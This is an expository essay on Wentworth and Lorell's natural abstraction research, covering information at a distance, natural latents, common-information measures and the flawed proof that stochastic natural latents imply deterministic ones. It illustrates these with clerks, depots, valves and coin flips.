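The clerks show how large this gap can be. Suppose each clerk reverses the note only once in a million copies. After a thousand copies the note still carries 0.99 bits about the original, so any crew would use it. After a million copies it carries about 0.013 bits. In the infinite limit it carries none, so the Telephone Theorem treats it the same as the note that clerks reverse 10% of the time. Hardly anything outside fundamental physics stays exactly the same forever, so most useful quantities are probably like this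 note, informative over long distances but not in the limit.

Part of the theorem still holds at finite distances, because the total loss along a chain can't exceed the information present at the start. If the first copy carries 1.5 bits, then at most 15 later steps can each lose a tenth of a bit or more, however long the chain is. Information that reaches the thousandth office must therefore have passed through nearly all the others almost intact. The bound does not rule out slow leaks or identify the scale at which an agent should start ignoring a quantity.

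Wentworth agreed that the infinite limits were a problem, and found that adding error terms to the old arguments gave fairly weak results. In May 2023, with help from David Lorell, he proposed the Lightcone Theorem as a better foundation. It also uses resampling, but only for a finite number of steps, T. Let X⁰ be the starting state, drawn from the system's ordinary distribution, and let Xᵀ be the state after T steps. The theorem is that parts of Xᵀ at least 2T links apart in the network are exactly independent given X⁰.

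The name comes from physics, where nothing can influence an event from outside its past light cone. In the resampling process, an influence can move only one link per step. If two variables are 2T links apart, no random choice made during resampling has had time to reach both, so anything they have in common must come from the starting state. A commenter suggested this short argument, and Wentworth thought it would probably work in place of his longer proof.

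The theorem gives exact independence at a finite distance, which Wentworth had not expected to be possible. However, the summary X⁰ is large because it is a complete state of the system. For example, for handwritten notes in a row of a thousand offices, with T = 5, the theorem guarantees that notes ten offices apart are independent given X⁰, which holds about 470 bits. Yet the total dependence among the hundred notes in every tenth office is less than 1 bit.

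Wentworth knew that X⁰ contained far more than he wanted. He planned to keep only the part that affects Xᵀ and then find a smaller approximation, but he described both finding the approximation and writing it down efficiently as open problems. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell instead look for conditions on a latent variable that let one agent translate it into another agent's terms.

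### How little survives?

None of these theorems shows that only a little information survives. If every clerk copied a million-bit file perfectly, as digital networks routinely do, all million bits would reach the last office, and the Telephone Theorem would still hold. Similarly, if the molecules in the box of gas followed exact, reversible laws, each complete snapshot would determine all the others, and the quantity that stayed constant would be the entire microscopic history. Energy and volume stand out only because something blurs the snapshots. Wentworth appeals to quantum uncertainty, which chaotic collisions quickly amplify, but a modeler's imprecise instruments would have a similar effect.

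In his February 2022 post, Wentworth called the claim that small summaries suffice "basically proven," provided the proofs held up, but admitted in the same passage that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Lang, Chan and Jenner objected that low dimension was the whole content of the claim. They agree that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they base this on examples and intuition. Their objection seems right, and it makes the experiments more important than the theorems on this point.

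In his main simulation, run in 2021, Wentworth built a network of 50,000 variables on a random flat mesh, where each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. He then picked far-apart neighborhoods of roughly 110 variables each and calculated the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in another. A singular value decomposition breaks such a table of covariances into separate patterns and gives the strength of each. In a linear system like this one, the summary needs as many variables as there are patterns with a strength above zero.

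When Wentworth compared neighborhoods of 109 and 129 variables, at most seven patterns stood out from rounding error, and he thought the true number was closer to three. He then compared the first neighborhood with a third and again found about three. The two strongest patterns in the first neighborhood were nearly the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. So in this network, much the same summary of the first neighborhood works for both of the others. Enlarging a neighborhood added variables to its boundary but did not make the summary larger. His slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* list covariance singular values that drop from 598,000 to 121, then 0.19 and 0.001.

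Wentworth made the test harder by setting the weights on the border between those weak enough for noise to erase everything at a distance and those strong enough for a single pattern to dominate the network. But he also chose a mesh in which most variables are many links apart, as they are in physical space. When he tried random graphs in which any two variables are only a few links apart, the summaries grew to ten or twelve variables and matched less reliably. Covariance is also an imperfect measure of information, since a variable that barely changes can have a tiny covariance with a distant one and still predict it well.

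Wentworth had planned to extend the method to more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear over small regions, but this failed because of chaos. A chaotic system's path wanders far away and returns close to where it started. Which information is lost depends on the whole loop, so it can't be determined by examining a small region. Wentworth believes that chaos produces many of the abstractions people use, so the simulation left out the mechanism he considers most important.

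A smaller test in August 2023 showed that the size of a summary depends on the precision required. In *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, Wentworth (2023) placed clusters of 500 and 450 particles in two unit cubes, the second shifted by two units along each axis. He asked how many numbers about the first cluster would be enough to predict its gravitational pull on the second, and measured this by how the potential at each point changed as the particles moved.

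The singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave a rough answer, and adding a few more made little difference until there were enough to reach the next step. About 120 components, far fewer than the first cluster's 1,500 coordinates, were enough to reduce the errors to the limits of the computer's arithmetic. Physicists would expect these steps because the standard expansion of a gravitational field has terms that come in groups, starting with three numbers for the center of mass. The steps also suggest how distance could separate a model into levels. Wentworth warned that the method does not work for discrete or chaotic systems.

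*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) provides related evidence from a real network. In the wiring of part of a fruit fly's brain, with 21,733 vertices, the singular values of the connection matrix decrease rapidly, so a relatively small number of patterns captures much of the wiring. This is encouraging, but a simple description of the wiring does not imply that little information travels between distant neurons.

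### What physics adds

Physicists have a well-developed method, called renormalization, for finding which details matter at larger scales. They replace groups of neighboring variables with fewer, coarser ones, work out the rules the coarser variables follow, and repeat. The clerks' row is a simple example. If we ignore every second office, each remaining clerk appears to reverse the note 18% of the time. The rate rises to 30% if we keep only every fourth office, and to 42% if we keep only every eighth. It approaches 50%, where the note is pure noise, while the error rate for the stamp stays at zero.

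In many physical systems, most terms in the microscopic rules shrink as we describe the system at larger and larger scales, and only a few persist. This is why a fluid near its critical point, where liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, can follow the same laws as a magnet about to lose its magnetization, even though their microscopic makeup has little in common.

In 2013 the physicists Benjamin Machta, Mark Transtrum, James Sethna and colleagues connected this to models in general, under the name parameter-space compression. They used Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a parameter alters a model's predictions. They compared fine and coarse observations of particles hopping along a line and of a simple model of a magnet. They could determine all of the microscopic parameters from fine observations, but only a few combinations of them from coarse ones.

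When a drop of dye spreads through a still pipe, each particle might hop one, two or three places in either direction, with a different probability for each. After many hops, the shape of the cloud depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of a single hop. The cloud's skewness, a measure of its lopsidedness, is a tenth that of a single hop after a hundred hops. An observer who sees only the cloud can't recover the individual probabilities, but doesn't need them to predict where the dye will go.

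This is probably the best theoretical support for small summaries, since it explains why whole classes of detail stop mattering. But it mostly concerns the parameters of a law, whereas Wentworth's hypothesis concerns the state of a particular system. A fluid at its critical point follows a law with few parameters, but it has fluctuations of every size, so its state at one moment may need a long description. Similarly, the crew could know the two numbers that govern how dye spreads and still need a long list of the places where it leaked in.

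### From distant information to human concepts

Even if little information survives at a distance, it may not match anyone's concepts. One commenter pointed out that every pixel of a person's visual field carries information from far away, but the person's model of the world contains much less information than that. Distance therefore limits what an agent could know about remote things, but the agent still has to choose among the details that reach it. Another commenter noted that "it is nighttime" and "illegal" are useful ideas without an obvious location, so it is hard to see what distance means for them. Wentworth's emphasis on redundancy helps with nighttime, because the sky, the streetlights and the clocks are all evidence of it.

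The theorems also define all of the surviving information at once, without dividing it into concepts. Lang, Chan and Jenner note that a gear's temperature and rotation speed are both redundant, but so is any mixture of the two, such as the temperature plus twice the speed. The results from this period don't explain why people use the separate quantities. No one had proved that evolution or training would lead a mind to adopt the surviving information as its concepts, either. Wentworth presented the link to human concepts only as a belief in *The Telephone Theorem*.

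Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed Wentworth's research in March 2023, as did Lang, Chan and Jenner. Soares credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a plan for the whole alignment problem, but said the technical ideas looked oversold whenever he examined them closely. This criticism fits the claim that smallness was "basically proven" better than it fits the Telephone Theorem, which has a sound proof. Lang, Chan and Jenner worried that Wentworth had not run a major experiment almost two years after announcing his plan to test the natural abstraction hypothesis.

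## What is a natural latent, and what does it guarantee?

In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell turned from information at a distance to translation between agents' models. They asked when an agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in the model of another agent that makes the same predictions. This is difficult because two theories can agree on every prediction and still have completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized.

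### One set of observations, two explanations

Suppose two of the city's depots each fill in a sheet every evening. Both sheets always correctly name the pumping station, East or West, that supplied the district that day. Each depot also records whether its own van started that morning. The two stations are equally likely, each van starts half the time, and whether a van starts is independent of the other van and of the station.

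Alice and Bob both predict the sheets as well as anyone could. Alice explains them with one latent variable, the station that was running. Bob, who has never thought about stations, believes the city follows one of four equally likely duty rosters each day. Under rosters 1 and 2 both sheets say East, and under rosters 3 and 4 both say West. For any pair of sheets, Alice's model gives the same probability as Bob's.

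In Wentworth and Lorell's notation, the observables are X₁ and X₂, here the two sheets. Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. Alice wants a guarantee that A is a function of B, whatever latent Bob uses. With these rosters she gets it, because anyone who knows Bob's roster number can work out the station. The station doesn't reveal whether Bob would say roster 1 or roster 2, so B is not a function of A.

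### Mediators and redunds

A latent M is a mediator if the observables are independent of one another once someone knows M:

P(x₁, x₂ | M) = P(x₁ | M) P(x₂ | M), or equivalently I(X₁; X₂ | M) = 0

Any information the observables share must then go through M. The station is a mediator because, once we know East is running on a given day, reading the first sheet doesn't further help us predict the second.

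A latent R is a redund if someone can work it out from each observable alone:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), or equivalently H(R | X₁) = H(R | X₂) = 0

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone looking at a photograph can recover a bicycle's color from any small patch of its frame. Both definitions extend to more than two observables. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund over the same observables.

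| Latent over the two sheets | Mediator? | Redund? |
|---|---|---|
| The station | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's roster number | Yes | No |
| Everything on the first sheet | Yes | No |
| A constant, such as the name of the city | No | Yes |
| Whether the first depot's van started | No | No |

A mediator can contain too much, as the roster number and the first sheet do, since both include details that the second sheet doesn't reveal. A redund can contain too little. The city's name, for example, is on every sheet but doesn't help explain why the sheets agree.

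### Why a mediator determines every redund

The central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is a redund over the same observables, then M determines R. The proof is short in the exact case. The observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both also equal R, so they are always equal. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so R has only one possible value for each value of M.

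For example, suppose on roster 1 days the station could still be East or West with equal probability. If the sheets were independent given the roster, they would list different stations on half of those days. But the sheets always list the same station, so the roster must determine the station.

A second proof uses entropy and also works when the conditions hold only approximately. It begins by splitting the uncertainty about R that remains after learning M into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave:

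H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁) ≤ I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | X₁)

The inequality holds because forgetting M can't reduce the uncertainty about R. To bound the first term on the right, add X₂ to R, which can only increase the information shared with X₁:

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(R, X₂; X₁ | M) = I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₂)

The last step uses the fact that X₁ can't provide more information about R than is still missing once X₂ is known. Combining the two lines gives

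H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

If M is an exact mediator and R is an exact redund, every term on the right is zero, so M leaves no uncertainty about R. If the conditions hold to within small errors, M leaves only a little uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound by manipulating Bayes nets. They mainly use a rule that lets them add an extra copy of a variable to any diagram containing something that nearly determines it, with a known loss of accuracy.

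Three properties of natural latents follow. Let N be a natural latent.

- Minimality: N is a redund, so every mediator determines it. No mediator over the same observables can contain less information than N.
- Maximality: N is a mediator, so it determines every redund. No redund can contain more.
- Uniqueness: if N and N′ are both natural latents, each determines the other. They are the same variable with different labels.

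In the depot example, any latent that fully explains the agreement between the sheets must determine which station was running. Anything that each sheet reveals on its own is in turn determined by which station was running.

### When Alice can guarantee a translation

Suppose the two agents agree on the probabilities of the observables and both their latents are mediators. Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem shows that Alice can then guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

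One direction is the minimality property. Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is a redund, so his determines hers.

For the other direction, suppose Alice has such a guarantee. It must hold for every mediator Bob could use, including the first sheet itself. The first sheet is a mediator because once it is known, nothing about it is left to vary, so it is trivially independent of the second. By the guarantee, it must therefore determine Alice's latent. The same argument shows that the second sheet must determine her latent too. So Alice's latent is a redund as well as a mediator, which makes it natural.

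This second half of the proof relies on Bob explaining why two sheets agree by citing only what the first sheet says, which few people would accept as an explanation. If Bob had to use the simplest mediator he could find, Alice might be able to translate some latents that aren't natural. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming the converse only when there are no further constraints. Real agents have limited memory and probably face such constraints, so the first half of the theorem seems more useful to the repair crew than the second.

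### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob must assign the same probabilities to the two observables, although they may disagree about everything else. Suppose Bob comes to believe that one depot names the wrong station one day in a hundred. In his model, the sheets no longer have any informative feature on which they always agree. Alice's station is not an exact redund for him, and the exact theorem does not apply.

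The two agents must also divide the world into the same parts. Suppose Bob cuts up the sheets and files both station entries in one folder and both van entries in another. The two folders are independent, so there is no connection between them for a latent variable to explain. The only natural latent is then a constant, and Bob no longer needs the concept of the station. Wentworth and Lorell usually imagine parts that are separate in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't require this or explain how two agents would settle on the same parts. One reviewer of their earlier presentation of the theory complained that it was unclear how to pick out the observables from a general stream of data.

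Finally, each agent's latent must account for the whole connection between the observables. If Bob only keeps a table of how often each pair of sheets has occurred, he can predict perfectly without any latent variable. The theorem then gives no reason to expect his model to represent the station separately.

When all three assumptions hold, Bob's latent determines Alice's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can easily work out how. The same reviewer imagined a learner with so much computing power that it replaces the concept "tree" with a complete catalog of types of tree. The catalog still contains the information in the original concept, but extracting it would take some inference. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world with natural latents and name those latents. They acknowledge that figuring out which word refers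 to which latent would still be hard.

Nor does either theorem assert that a natural latent exists. Both describe what follows if Alice has one. In many cases she can't.

### When does an exact natural latent exist?

An exact natural latent over X₁ and X₂ exists if and only if the observables are independent given a deterministic constraint between them. If N is a natural latent, redundancy means that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint like those in the Telephone Theorem. Mediation means that the observables are independent given the value of this constraint. Conversely, if two observables are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value is a natural latent.

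The condition is easy to check in a table of joint probabilities. This is the table for the two sheets, with the first depot's sheet in the rows and the second depot's in the columns:

| | East, van starts | East, van fails | West, van starts | West, van fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **East, van starts** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **East, van fails** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **West, van starts** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
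| **West, van fails** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

A redund must have the same value on any two sheets that can occur together. If we follow these links from cell to cell, we see that a redund can't change within the East block or within the West block. It can differ only between the blocks, so the most informative redund is the block label. Here the sheets are also independent within each block, so the label is a natural latent.

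A result proved in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) provides another test for whether an exact natural latent exists. The test merges values of X₁ that lead to the same predictions about X₂, and values of X₂ that lead to the same predictions about X₁. An exact natural latent exists if and only if each merged variable determines the other. For the sheets, merging removes the vans and leaves East or West for each variable, so the test succeeds.

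It fails for the valve under Mill Street and its log, which is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations of valve and log can occur:

| | Log says open | Log says shut |
|---|---|---|
| **Valve open** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Valve shut** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose f₁(valve) = f₂(log) with probability 1. An open valve can occur with either log entry, so f₂ must have the same value for both entries, and f₁ must have that value too. The only redund is therefore a constant. A constant can be a mediator only if the valve and the log are independent, but they share 0.53 bits of information. So a bit and a noisy copy of it have no exact natural latent.

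The same argument works for any table without zeros. As Wentworth and Lorell noted in the earlier presentation, such a distribution has an exact natural latent only if its variables are all independent, and then the latent is a constant. Dependent variables can therefore have an exact natural latent only if some combinations of values are impossible, and real measurements rarely rule out any combination completely.

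### How much do two variables have in common?

Information theorists had studied both halves of the definition decades earlier, as competing answers to the question of what two variables have in common. Péter Gács and János Körner measured the largest redund in 1973, and Aaron Wyner measured the smallest mediator in 1975:

C_GK(X₁; X₂) = max H(R), over all redunds R

C_W(X₁; X₂) = min I(X₁, X₂; M), over all mediators M

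The Gács–Körner common information is the most information two people can each extract from their own observations while being certain to agree. Every pair of variables has a largest redund, which is unique up to relabeling, as *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) explains, although it may be a constant.

Wyner's quantity measures how much randomness two separate machines must share to imitate the pair. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) describes this interpretation in detail. The machines may also use private randomness, so they don't need to share details such as the state of a van.

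Mutual information always lies between the two measures:

C_GK ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C_W

A redund contains at most the information the observables share, and a mediator contains at least that much, because everything they share must go through it. The post *two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the most a redund can contain, the information shared, and the least a mediator can contain are all equal. The table compares these three quantities, in bits, for pairs from the city.

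| Pair of observables | Largest redund | Mutual information | Smallest mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two depots' sheets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same sheets, if they name different stations 1% of the time | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| The valve and its log, wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Two independent logs of the valve, each wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Pressures at two ends of a main, with a joint bell curve and correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.58 |

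The second row shows how fragile an exact natural latent is. An occasional disagreement puts a small probability in every cell that was zero, so the two blocks of the table merge into one. Banerjee (2015) describes a pair with the same structure in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*. The largest redund falls from 1 bit to 0 if errors have any nonzero probability. But mutual information falls only slightly, and someone who reads one sheet can still predict the station on the other with 99% accuracy.

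The vans don't affect any of these figures. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that both kinds of common information stay the same if we replace each variable with only the part of it that carries information about the other.

For the noisy copy, the smallest mediator is a third bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The valve and the log each behave like copies of it with an error rate of a. Two such copies disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), which must equal 0.1, so a is about 5.3%. If h(p) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p, Wyner's formula gives

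C_W = 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(0.053) ≈ 1 + 0.47 − 0.60 = 0.87 bits

The two logs are independent copies of the valve's state, each with a 10% error rate, so by the same formula the valve's state is the smallest mediator between them. The valve is a real object, and its state is the smallest full explanation of why the logs agree, but it isn't a natural latent over them, because either log alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If Alice explains the logs by the valve and Bob uses the first log as his latent, his latent doesn't determine hers, so hers can't be translated exactly into his. The valve's state would come close to being a natural latent only if each observable contained more evidence of it, such as several independent readings at each depot.

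### The same definition in cryptography

Cryptographers arrived at natural latents through a different problem. Suppose Alice and Bob want to produce a random pair of sheets, one each, with the right joint probabilities. They may talk to each other, but neither should learn more about the other's sheet than their own sheet reveals. They can toss a coin together to choose the station, and then each can privately toss a coin for the van. The joint toss tells neither of them anything extra, since the station appears on both sheets.

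This method needs a shared variable that each person can read off their own sheet and that explains the entire connection between the sheets. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran say that such a variable "perfectly resolves" the pair in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (2012), and their conditions are exactly those for a natural latent. Wang and colleagues report that people who follow the rules but are curious about each other's results can produce a pair securely just by talking only when the common information equals the mutual information. To imitate the valve and its noisy log securely, they would need another source of linked randomness.

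This history is evidence that the definition is sound, since researchers with no interest in concepts or world models had also found it useful. It also means the exact theory was largely known. Wentworth and Lorell add the connection to translation between agents and a version of the theorems that tolerates small errors, which most of their examples need.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one example numerically. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

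The coin's bias is an exact mediator, because the two batches are independent once someone knows it. The first batch's median is nearly a redund, because Carol can read it directly from the first batch and can usually guess it from the second. When she sees only the second batch, her remaining uncertainty about the first median is about 0.058 bits on average, calculated with a short computer program that averages the median's entropy over every possible number of heads in the second batch.

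This follows from a rough calculation. A batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Carol is therefore unsure of the other median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In that range the median is nearly a fair coin toss, with an entropy of about 1 bit. Multiplying the probability by the entropy gives an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits.

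The theorem then limits how much uncertainty about the median can remain for someone who knows the bias. If both redundancy errors are at most 0.058 bits, the limit is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But one of the errors here is zero, because the first batch fixes its own median exactly. With separate errors, the inequality gives

H(median | bias) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits

The actual value is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly tight.

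The example illustrates the theorem about mediators and redunds, but neither variable is both, so neither is a natural latent in the strict sense. The median doesn't mediate, because we should expect many more heads in the second batch after 900 heads in the first than after 600, although the median is the same. The bias mediates, but a batch doesn't determine it exactly.

With one flip in each batch, the approximation fails. If every bias is equally likely, the two flips match with probability 2/3. The second is then a noisy copy of the first, with an error rate of 1/3, and the two have no exact natural latent. In their earlier presentation, Wentworth and Lorell say that no good approximate latent exists either, because two flips are not enough data to identify the bias.

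### A die, a gas and a row of clerks

Wentworth and Lorell also describe three systems where they expect approximate natural latents, but they don't calculate the errors. In one, someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. The rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it. But their definition requires each observable to determine the latent by itself, and a single roll reveals very little about the bias. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables, which they expect to give much better error bounds. For the crew, this suggests comparing whole districts or whole weeks of records rather than single entries.

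The exact frequencies in the 1,000 rolls can't replace the unknown bias as the natural latent. Suppose there were 170 sixes in all. If the first half contains 90 of them, the second half must contain exactly 80. Knowing the total makes the halves dependent, so the frequencies are not a mediator. They aren't a redund either, since neither half is enough to determine the total. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this kind of extra precision.

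A gas at equilibrium in a fixed container is a more convincing case. Consider two chunks of the gas that are small compared with the container but hold a great many molecules. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately a redund. Because chaotic collisions scramble the details, chunks that aren't too close together should be approximately independent given the temperature, so temperature is also approximately a mediator.

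The theorem then applies to any other description of the same chunks. A complete record of all the gas between them could explain their connection, so it must nearly determine the temperature. Another description might record only whether each chunk is hotter than 50°C, which the temperature nearly determines. If the pressure can vary separately, the natural latent is the pair of temperature and pressure. The argument relies on familiar physics, and the large number of molecules makes it plausible that the errors are tiny.

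The third system is a Markov chain in which one part of the state almost never changes over many steps, while the rest stops depending on where it started. Wentworth and Lorell expect the lasting part to be an approximate natural latent between the beginning and end of those steps. The clerks who reverse one note in ten are an example. Their north-or-south stamp is an exact redund over the original entry and the tenth copy. Given the stamp, the entry and the copy share only 0.008 bits of information.

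Natural latents also improve on the infinite limit because the modeler can choose which two observables to compare. Suppose clerks reverse the note only once in a million copies. The approximate natural latent between the original entry and the thousandth copy then includes both the stamp and the note, while the stamp alone is enough between the original entry and the millionth copy.

But neither choice works well over a range between these distances. After about 112,000 copies, the note is wrong 10% of the time, like the valve's log. If Alice leaves the note out of her latent, 0.53 bits of shared information remain unexplained. If she includes the original note, a reader of the latest copy is still missing 0.47 bits about the original.

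## Do the guarantees survive approximation?

Almost all real records contain occasional errors, such as the two depots' sheets naming different stations one day in a hundred. Such errors rule out an exact natural latent, so the theory is useful for real systems only if its guarantees nearly hold for latents that nearly meet its conditions. When Wentworth and Lorell first presented natural latents, they said that handling approximation had been a major missing piece.

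An approximate guarantee is easy to get for the sheets. If Alice's latent is the station named on the first sheet, it explains the whole connection between the sheets. The first sheet determines this latent, and the second leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. By the inequality for mediators and redunds, any latent of Bob's that fully explains the connection leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

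In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a variable counts as approximately determined when its remaining entropy is close to zero. According to a footnote, this may not imply other meanings of the phrase, such as that some function gives the right value with high probability. That meaning does follow when the entropy is small, because the best guess about a variable is wrong with a probability of at most half its remaining entropy in bits. Someone who knows Bob's latent can therefore name Alice's station with at most a 4% chance of error.

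### Two kinds of approximate natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell have used two definitions of a natural latent Λ with error at most ε. Both require approximate mediation:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε

They differ over redundancy. A stochastic natural latent satisfies

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

while a deterministic natural latent satisfies

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Under the first definition, someone who has read one sheet learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. The second definition is stricter, since it requires that they have almost nothing left to learn about the latent from any source. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one.

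The converse fails even without approximation. Suppose Alice's latent is the station together with the result of a coin toss that nobody recorded. Neither sheet contains information about the toss, so the second sheet adds nothing to the first, and the latent is an exact stochastic natural latent. But each sheet leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The table gives the errors, in bits, for this latent and three others.

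| Latent | Observables | Mediation error | Each stochastic redundancy error | Each deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The station | The two sheets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The station and an unrecorded coin toss | The two sheets | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The valve's state | Two logs, each wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| A coin's bias, to 20 binary digits | Two batches of 1,000 flips | About 0 | 0.5 | 15.6 |

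The coin's bias is the more realistic example of the difference. A thousand flips can't reveal its last digits, so most of its 20 bits remain unknown. Another thousand flips narrow the estimate only by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. This half bit doesn't shrink as the two batches get longer, so even as a stochastic natural latent, the bias has an error that is small only compared with the 3.9 bits the batches share.

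Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables where each mediates between the other two. But they give a weaker guarantee about translation. In an earlier version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee only that Alice's latent was a "stochastic function" of Bob's. If Alice's latent includes the unrecorded toss, Bob's roster determines the station but not the toss. He can toss his own coin to generate a value with the right probabilities, but he can't work out the value of Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell later called that version of the paper mediocre, mainly because of this "ugly and confusing caveat".

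### The conjecture and its first proof

In the exact case, discarding the noise from a stochastic natural latent leaves the block label, which is a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof and said that an error two or three times as large would be fine.

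The coin shows why this is difficult. Carol could drop the last digits of the bias until one batch of flips nearly determines the digits that remain. But as she drops digits, the remaining ones explain less of the connection between the batches. A proof would have to show that every pair of observables has a deterministic latent that keeps both errors small.

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof began by resampling the latent, replacing its value with a new one drawn using only what X₂ reveals about it. Given X₂, X₁ then provides no further information about the new value, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. They believed they had already shown that this step increases the other errors by only a small factor.

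They then considered latents that are Pareto optimal, meaning no other latent does better on one condition without doing worse on another. When one redundancy error is zero, the equations for such an optimum imply that any two values of the latent that can occur with the same value of X₂ lead to identical predictions, so merging them loses nothing. After all such mergers, the latent is an exact function of X₂. The argument gave no method for finding the optimum.

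One commenter illustrated the result with a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. Neither observation reveals the exact temperature. But if both change at about the same point, a variable for whether the temperature is above or below that point is approximately a deterministic natural latent.

### The flaw in resampling

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty themselves. When the proof appeared, they worked through it hoping to improve its bound, and after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

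The flaw was in the argument that resampling does little harm. That argument shrank two distributions until their differences were tiny, then replaced the KL divergence with a simpler formula that works when distributions are close. But the probabilities shrank along with the differences. If 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.0002 and 0.0001, the gap shrinks, but the first is still twice the second. KL divergence depends on such ratios, so the simpler formula wasn't accurate.

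Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numerical counterexamples and taken them for rounding errors. Harwood and Gillen checked theirs with high-precision arithmetic and found a bug in their software in the process. With Lorell's help, they then strengthened the counterexamples until the damage from resampling had no upper limit.

Rare events can cause this. Suppose that the first depot's flood alarm sounds on one day in a million, and the second depot's alarm sounds on half of those days and never alone. Let the latent be whether there is a serious flood, which occurs exactly when both alarms sound. The second alarm always determines whether there is a flood, while the first leaves it uncertain only on the one day in a million when it sounds. The redundancy error is therefore zero given the second alarm and one millionth of a bit given the first.

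We now redraw the latent from the first alarm alone, tossing a coin whenever it sounds to decide whether the new latent is "flood". On some days the new latent will be "flood" although the second alarm is silent. Given only that the second alarm is silent, the probability of "flood" is about one in four million, but it rises to one half if we also learn that the first alarm sounded. Averaged over all days, this difference gives a redundancy error of about 5.3 millionths of a bit, more than five times the original. If the alarm sounds on only one day in 10¹², redrawing multiplies the error by about ten, and this factor keeps increasing as alarms become rarer.

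The example does not count against the conjecture itself, because the original latent was already nearly deterministic before resampling made it worse. Still, Wentworth and Lorell soon thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

### Was KL divergence the wrong measure?

Wentworth and Lorell considered other ways to measure errors, including one that counts only errors in predictions about the observables and ignores the latent. But forcing a latent to be redundant changes how it depends on the observables without changing their distribution, so the redundancy error would always be zero under this measure. Failures of mediation could also go undetected, because errors at different values of the latent can cancel out, even though an agent that had learned the latent's value would still make them.

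Another option was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Neither probability can be more than twice the average, which prevents the extreme ratios that rare events produce. Harwood and Gillen report that the conjecture seemed to be true under this measure. But they kept trying to prove it for KL divergence, and looked for pairs of observables whose best deterministic latent was much worse than their best stochastic one. When each observable had two values, they never found a total deterministic error more than about 1.82 times the total stochastic error. With three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79.

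The valve and its log, which is wrong 10% of the time, are close to the worst case they found. A constant latent leaves all 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. A copy of the log explains all of the shared information, but knowing the valve's state still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the copy. In their searches, they found no deterministic latent that did better than these two for a pair like this one.

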